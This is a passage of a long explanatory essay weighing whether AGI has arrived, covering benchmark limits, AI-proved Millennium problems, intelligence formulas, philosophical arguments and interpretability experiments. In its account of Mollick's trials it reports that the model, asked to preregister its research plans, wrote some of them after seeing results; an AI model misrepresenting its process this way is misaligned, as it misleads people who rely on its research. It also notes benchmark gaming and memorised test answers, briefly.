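Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, came to a similar view when he tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026. For one task, he asked it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, which he knew of no public instructions for doing. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked first time.

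Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan. But he stopped before any customer paid, partly because some of the systems the plan relied on did not exist yet. The trial showed that Fable could plan a business but did not show whether it could run one.

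For another assignment, Fable rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It made a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was childish. Fable's explanations of a poem's rhythm or choice of words left out what Auden had written about it. Fable could fix each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

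Finally, Mollick asked Fable for an original research paper. It found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and cut nothing. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans in advance, but it didn't do this properly and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

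Mollick called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. His evidence is one expert's opinion of a few assignments he chose himself, and nobody gave the same assignments to people for comparison. Nor has anyone fully checked the paper's results. But an automatic marker would probably miss the weaknesses he found. Software can check whether a website works or a calculation is right, but it is much harder to write a program that decides whether a course is dull or a paper should have ended 100 pages earlier.

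### Why scores and work differ

Testers like tasks that a computer can mark because the marking is cheap and consistent. Developers like them too, because software can then reward a model automatically each time it succeeds. As METR's note points out, anything that software can grade can also become training material, so these tests tend to cover the work that models have trained on most.

METR's November update included tasks that software can't easily mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In contrast, test makers' preference for tasks that current models can't do, as with ARC-AGI, lowers scores, but only at first.

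Faulty and leaked questions distort scores too. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so the highest scores may partly reflect memorization.

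The origins of the problems help explain the faults. In another analysis of coding tests, OpenAI explains that open-source developers wrote the descriptions for one another, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Someone who hadn't followed the discussion could solve the stated problem in a different way and fail the tests.

Real work also depends on context that nobody writes down. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project would usually need less time. An agent may match the newcomer and still be far behind a colleague who knows the project. When context is missing, it isn't always clear who is to blame. Mollick wondered whether the dull website reflected Fable's poor taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

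The tests involve almost no interaction with other people. None of the tasks that METR used in January required talking to a person, though most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR therefore can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, or whether it would need the same feedback from a manager. Mollick excluded interaction with other people from his definition of AGI, and his business trial ended before the AI had to deal with customers.

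Systems are even further behind on physical work. In January METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Poor perception also limits systems on some office work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

### How quickly the gaps are closing

The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months. This is the best evidence for people who expect AGI soon, who can argue that all of these gaps are temporary. The score can't keep rising at that rate, because another sixfold rise would take it to nearly 100%. AI systems presumably completed the easiest projects first, and the remaining ones may take longer.

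Agents also made steady progress on OpenAI's tasks. In March 2026 they completed 23% of tasks that took two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam objects that the 80% horizon at OpenAI, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both could be true if agents are improving faster at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

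METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores from nine benchmarks and found similar exponential growth outside software, often from a much lower starting point. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If they double every four to seven months, these skills are about two to four years behind. This estimate is rough because most of the published scores were single percentages for a whole benchmark.

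The evidence on quality is less encouraging. METR's study of rejected code found signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, although this was one of the study's weaker results and the agents it tested are now at least a year old. There is no trend in judgement to extrapolate yet. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR in November was useful, but scores on the Remote Labor Index also started close to zero.

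## Has general intelligence already arrived, and is it one thing?

People who say that AGI has arrived usually accept that current systems make odd mistakes or forget what they learned yesterday, but reply that people have weaknesses too and still count as generally intelligent. The strength of that reply depends partly on whether general intelligence is one thing that a system can have more or less of, or a loose name for many abilities that happen to go together in people.

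### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case that general intelligence has already arrived. They assume that people have general intelligence, as they think the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have done. They acknowledge that some people doubt this, but set the doubt aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

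Their standard combines breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as language, mathematics, science and practical reasoning. Depth means doing well in those areas, not just producing something that looks relevant. A system only has to match ordinary people. It doesn't have to be perfect, know everything or outperform the best experts, because almost nobody meets those conditions.

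Some of the evidence comes from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then say which was human. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues add evidence of expert ability, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They don't think a machine has to make revolutionary discoveries to count as generally intelligent, since hardly any human makes one.

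Chen and colleagues also answer the common objection that language models have no bodies. They reply that someone who communicates only through text or a synthetic voice can be as intelligent as anyone else. Another common objection is that models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues respond that evolution gave the child a long head start, and that slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability less real. They accuse some sceptics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" for naming a new limit whenever a system passes the old one.

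The argument works well against anyone who asks more of machines than of people. It is weaker when a system has gaps that ordinary people don't, such as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. Chen and colleagues could reply that people with amnesia are still generally intelligent. But that reply addresses only one gap at a time, and the standard doesn't specify how many gaps a system may have.

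### Replies to the argument

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what states do, not what they are made of. He considers the argument circular because Chen and colleagues use intelligent behaviour to prove intelligence, which works only for readers who already accept that intelligence is nothing more than behaving intelligently.

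The argument isn't quite circular. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour every day without having settled any theory of mind, so behaviour can be evidence of intelligence without being the same thing. But they can also be more confident about other people because other people have brains like their own. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, which was built to predict text. Still, we can't tell what a model learned just from knowing what it was trained to do. Whether behaving intelligently is enough for understanding is a separate dispute.

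Other critics accept that behaviour matters but think Chen and colleagues looked at the wrong behaviour. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. AI's low scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects seem to support this, but most adults couldn't produce a professional animation or a set of architectural drawings either. The index shows how far AI is from replacing specialists, while Chen and colleagues claimed only that AI matches ordinary people.

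The philosophy post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and then switch to "AGI", a term that for many people now implies much more. Someone could accept that current models have general intelligence in the sense that an average adult does, but still deny that any system meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. The *Nature* argument supports only the more modest claim that current models have general intelligence in the first sense.

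### What company leaders claimed in September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the headline results included a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

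Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence includes a value judgement about which work is economically valuable.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus's criticism was fair. Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips that Astra runs on.

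Marcus has published a standard of his own. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A system would have to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
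- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help

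Forrester complains that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is fair, because Brundage needs an AI to do eight tasks to win and only seven can be done without prize-winning work. An AI could match almost everyone alive and Brundage would still lose. The bet is therefore a reasonable test of how far AI will get by 2027, but a poor definition of AGI. Marcus also helped to write the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't require prize-winning work.

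### Two Millennium Prize problems

Some people think AI has already made discoveries of prize-winning quality, at least in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. Within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, two AI companies announced that their systems had solved or helped to solve one of them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. Under the official wording, proving any one of four statements solves the problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force acting on it always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

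OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of statements C and D of the official problem. A smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches so that its speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays finite. This meets the official terms but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

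The proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, run as about 10,000 agents that could search a stored copy of the internet and run code. The agents took about 88 hours. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, assigned different statements to different groups of agents, and passed useful results between groups. The staff also moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after a smaller team of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Human mathematicians had already spent years constructing breakdowns with outside forces.

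Astra then translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run this check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

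The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of one half. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the Lean code for his and Claude's proof on 20 November 2026.

The evidence for this proof is now much better than a blogger's report. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it. (Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean.) The check covered four points:

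- Experts had already reviewed Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the Mathlib statement, not an easier one that resembles it.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages.

The third point guards against proving something other than what mathematicians care about, a mistake the kernel can't catch because it checks only that the conclusion follows.

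Accounts of the remaining checks differ slightly. The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof. A day later, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report based on a log kept by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, said the kernel was still re-checking the full export. The accounts may differ because the kernel had already accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Other checkers had accepted the whole export by then, so an error is very unlikely.

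The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean the institute doubted the proof.

To add to the confusion, Anthropic had announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the lower limit on the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis. An employee who wasn't a mathematician had mostly just told the model to keep going. This did not prove the hypothesis, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from those methods to the full hypothesis. The November proof was separate work, and a professional mathematician took part in it.

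It is harder to say how much of the November proof was Claude's. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This credits Claude with much of the last stage, but not necessarily with the ideas behind it. Many reports repeated that the work filled 250,000 pages, but WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke.

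Mathematicians don't yet know why the proof works. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). That limits what mathematicians can learn from the proof for now, but it doesn't make the achievement any less difficult.

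Both results are excellent evidence of depth but weak evidence of breadth, because in mathematics, unlike most paid work, a computer can check every attempt. The Navier–Stokes result also came from thousands of agents working at once, so it's unclear what comparing it with one ordinary person would mean.

### Musk, LeCun and Wang

On 22 November, Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by announcing superintelligence, which is a bigger claim than AGI. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "unequivocal" in its headline and "undeniable" in its text, but in both he says superintelligence is arriving and welcomes everyone to the singularity. He didn't identify the model or give any evidence beyond the proof.

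Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes the objection that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training.

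LeCun's examples count against claims of superintelligence, since a system that is better than people at virtually everything should be able to drive. They are weaker evidence against claims of AGI, because many definitions leave out physical work. His point about 20 hours matters for definitions based on how efficiently a system learns, although nobody knows how much of the learner's previous 17 years should also count as training.

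Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be intelligent enough for other fields, because proving it is harder than nearly anything else people do with their minds. If the system fails in those fields, he thinks it lacks knowledge and context, not "raw intelligence".

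This inference works only if raw intelligence is a single quantity and problems in every field differ in how much of it they need. Then a system that has solved the hardest problem has enough for the easier ones. But if different fields need different abilities, a proof in number theory shows little about whether the same system could run a business or notice that a course is dull.

### One number for every agent

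The most ambitious attempt to treat intelligence as one quantity is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected dozens of definitions and distilled them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

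An environment is anything an agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a maze, a stock market or a game of chess. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program counts for 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024. Without a weighting like this, the infinitely many complicated environments would outweigh the simple ones.

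As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the result exactly. A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it, and the formula allows any language that can express every program.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent X expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, and agent Y expects the reverse. On the first reference machine, the maze takes 3 bits and the market takes 10:

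X = (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/1,024 × 0.1) ≈ 0.113

Y = (1/8 × 0.1) + (1/1,024 × 0.9) ≈ 0.013

X appears to be more than eight times as intelligent as Y. On another machine, where the market takes 3 bits and the maze takes 10, the agents' scores are swapped, although neither agent has changed.

This problem matters for Legg and Hutter's formula, although mathematicians usually dismiss it with a theorem. Program lengths on any two such machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one into programs for the other. A fixed difference hardly matters for very long programs, but the formula uses length as an exponent, so a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. The shortest programs also carry most of the total weight, and a fixed difference affects them most.

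In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how serious this problem can be. They proved that for any fixed behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes any departure from it. By the same method, the best possible agent on one machine can score close to the worst on another. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

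Ruling out such contrived machines and allowing only natural ones would probably exclude the rankings that favour doing nothing, but no agreed definition of "natural" picks out a single machine. So the formula can't rank agents until someone decides which environments matter most. Chollet's formula explicitly leaves the same choice to the tester.

### Are people general?

LeCun thinks even people don't have general intelligence. In December 2025 he dismissed the idea as an illusion, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He holds that evolution specialised people for a narrow set of problems, and that they seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve.

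He supported this with a calculation about sight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, it can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, is a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. LeCun estimated that it would take about 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe all the connections in a brain, which allows at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. Since 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000 digits and 3.2 × 10^15 has only 16, all possible brains together could carry out only a tiny fraction of the rules.

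Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be best at everything, and any real one needs some specialisation. But he argued that the brain, like a computer, can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Musk sided with Hassabis.

LeCun's calculation is correct, but it implies a standard of generality that nothing could meet. Nearly all the rules he counts are random lists of yes and no, and no machine that fits in the universe could carry them out either. If "general" meant coping with all of them, the word would be useless. But Hassabis's "given enough time, memory and data" leaves out most of what people care about, since a very slow learner with unlimited time could satisfy it too.

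Both could agree that people cope with a wide range of problems that have some structure, in the kind of world they live in, but they would still disagree about where people sit in that range. If LeCun is right that human abilities are a particular collection of specialisations, there is no reason to expect machines to acquire the same collection, or to reach human level in all of them at about the same time.

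### One factor in the scores

In a 2024 paper in the journal *Intelligence*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others, and that a single general factor accounted for much of this, as it does in people. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain.

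Other analyses find more than one dimension of ability. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on cognitive profiles, and three colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that three factors fitted the results better than one, and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found in 2025 that a single dimension of general capability explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. A smaller second dimension distinguished Claude models from others, because they were relatively good at acting as agents and weaker at mathematics and tasks involving images.

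This supports the view of people such as Wang. If one factor drives most scores, a company that improves it should see gains on nearly all tasks, including ones it didn't train for. A single factor would also explain why the same few models lead on so many benchmarks.

However, a general factor describes differences between models, not the workings of any one of them. Big hospitals tend to do better than small ones at both surgery and psychiatry, because they have more money and staff. Surgery and psychiatry would then share a general factor across hospitals, but they would still be different skills. In the same way, companies that spend more on computing power and data tend to get models that are better at everything.

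A general factor also cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks, such as lasting memory. A high general factor therefore shows that a model is good compared with other models, but the model may still be far below people at something important.

### Is AGI worth aiming at?

Some critics conclude that the concept of AGI does more harm than good. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people in AI tend to picture intelligence as a single resource that a machine can keep accumulating, while researchers who study minds more often see a set of capacities shaped by a creature's body and way of life. She wants long-term research on intelligence, rather than arguments in the media, to settle what AGI means and what it would lead to.

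*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They say it also lets developers put off deciding what a system should be general for and who should have a say in that decision. They would rather have researchers state specific goals and pursue many of them.

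The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they contrast it with the first nuclear explosion, which clearly worked and changed military power at once. They expect no comparable threshold in AI, because the effects of a new system depend on how quickly people find uses for it and reorganise their work. A company could build something that met a popular definition of AGI and find that the economy looked the same the following year. Marcus agrees that there is no single moment, but his reason, given in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, is that intelligence has many dimensions and progress on them is uneven.

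Defenders of the term "AGI" can answer that it indicates a direction of progress even if its endpoint is vague. Systems in 2026 can do a far wider range of things than those of 2020, and "more general" describes that change well, even though nobody can say exactly where generality starts. The term can also be useful for planning, because a government that expects systems to take over more and more kinds of mental work can prepare without deciding which system will be the first AGI.

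I find no conflict between this defence and most of what the critics say about arrival.

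## Does good performance show understanding?

In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues treated intelligent behaviour as good evidence of intelligence. But two systems can give the same answers by very different methods. One pupil may know how to multiply while another has memorised the times tables up to 12. Only a question beyond 12 × 12, such as 13 × 14, can tell them apart.

Some philosophers argue that no performance, however good, could show that a machine understands anything. Experimenters have asked the narrower question of whether a trained network gets its answers from a general method, such as a procedure for multiplying, or from many special cases.

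### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation without doing anything that resembles thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The argument runs:

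1. An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations, so a complete list is possible in principle.
2. A machine with this list would reply as sensibly as a person for the whole hour.
3. The machine has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking.
4. Therefore the ability to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence.

Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones would soon outgrow any storage. Block accepted this, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. For real machines, though, the storage limit supports his opponents. A system that converses well about almost anything can't have stored all its replies, so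 it must produce most of them by a method that needs less storage.

A functionalist can agree with Block, although people sometimes take his machine as a refutation of functionalism. Functionalism defines mental states by what they do. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury normally causes and that makes a creature pull away and want relief, whether the creature runs on neurons or silicon. The theory concerns the states between input and output, and Block's machine has almost none of the right kind. It has no belief about Lima, for instance, that it could use in two different replies. If it prints "my sister lives in Lima" and later gives the correct time there, that is only because a programmer stored those two lines together.

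Block's argument refutes the idea that intelligence is only a disposition to behave intelligently. Functionalists who deny his third premise have a harder case to make, because they must say that looking up an answer can be a way of thinking.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) goes further, because it applies to every program. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. Native speakers find his answers perfect, but he has no idea what any of them mean.

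Searle later set out the argument in premises:

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form alone is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. The man does everything a computer would do when running the program, and he understands nothing.

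Most functionalists reply that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two systems, and that the English speaker might have no access to what the other one understood.

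Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle said that the cameras' signals would reach the man as just more symbols. A third reply is to have the program copy the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle replied that simulating a brain no more produces understanding than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. But functionalists think understanding is more like calculation than like rain, and a simulated calculation gives a real answer.

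Searle's argument depends on an intuition about a process that nobody can picture. If the man worked through a trillion-parameter model at one multiplication per second, each word would take him more than 30,000 years. Intuitions about such a case don't deserve much trust, which weakens Searle's support for the third premise but doesn't show that the premise is false.

Searle's room also answers every question correctly, by assumption. So even if he is right that the room understands nothing, a machine like it could meet every definition of AGI based on capability. His argument applies equally to tidy and messy programs, so no discovery about a network's inner structure could count for or against it. Experiments on that structure concern understanding in a more modest sense, which is having a compact model of a subject and being able to use it for new purposes.

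### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers falling apples, tides and comets:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

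Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position instead of the next word. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

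The researchers then gave the trained network a new job, which was to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, and none was Newton's. One of them was:

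F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

According to this formula, distance makes no difference to gravity.

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a system's tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. They made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, and retrained a copy of the network on each. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for similar physical states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones. The method uses only the network's answers on new tasks and doesn't examine its internal workings.

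The force test has a possible flaw. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force on the planet from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the larger version by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also ran a simple method that compares each case with the two most similar known ones, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples. That comparison somewhat favors the simple method, which received the masses directly, while the network had to infer them. Still, the network clearly failed to apply anything like Newton's law to a closely related task.

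### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of this failure on the rounding. The network starts with unrelated codes for the 7,000 coordinate values, so it has to learn that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. They examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly learned this. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network with such a poor map of positions can't measure distance reliably, let alone use it to calculate a force.

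They trained new networks on unrounded coordinates and added noise during training, which taught the networks to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions each network could use. The internal values almost perfectly encoded the size and shape of the ellipse when a network could use 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it could use only two.

A standard approximation makes this less mysterious. For short time steps, Newton's laws of motion give:

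Next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path, and its size depends on the force. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing that last term, but a network given a hundred can fit a curve to them and extend it.

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because small errors in a few positions affected it less. A developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that relied less on forces. Fitting an ellipse works for a lone planet, but it would give wrong predictions if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on cases unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

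Both experiments used small networks trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions and ten true force values, which were not identified as forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas behind them were wrong. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, so being able to state a law did not ensure that they would apply it. But many physics students might also fail to think of gravity if given a column of unlabelled numbers.

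### Two networks, one skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 images, and the site produced variations on them for the next round. A small neural network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. After many rounds, visitors had bred pictures of butterflies, cars and a skull.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to copy the skull. The training used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, and produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

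Because each network takes only a position as input, the researchers could draw the activity of every neuron as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were a patchwork, and the two sides matched only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network sometimes made the skull wink or open its mouth. In the trained network, every such change produced a meaningless distortion.

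Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They compare this to a program in which someone has pasted the same calculation into dozens of files. The opposite is a unified factored representation, where each regularity occurs once and independent features stay separate.

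One objection is that the trained network might be orderly if viewed differently, since a meaningful feature can be spread over many neurons. The researchers looked at combinations of neurons and at random changes to many weights at once, and the difference between the networks remained.
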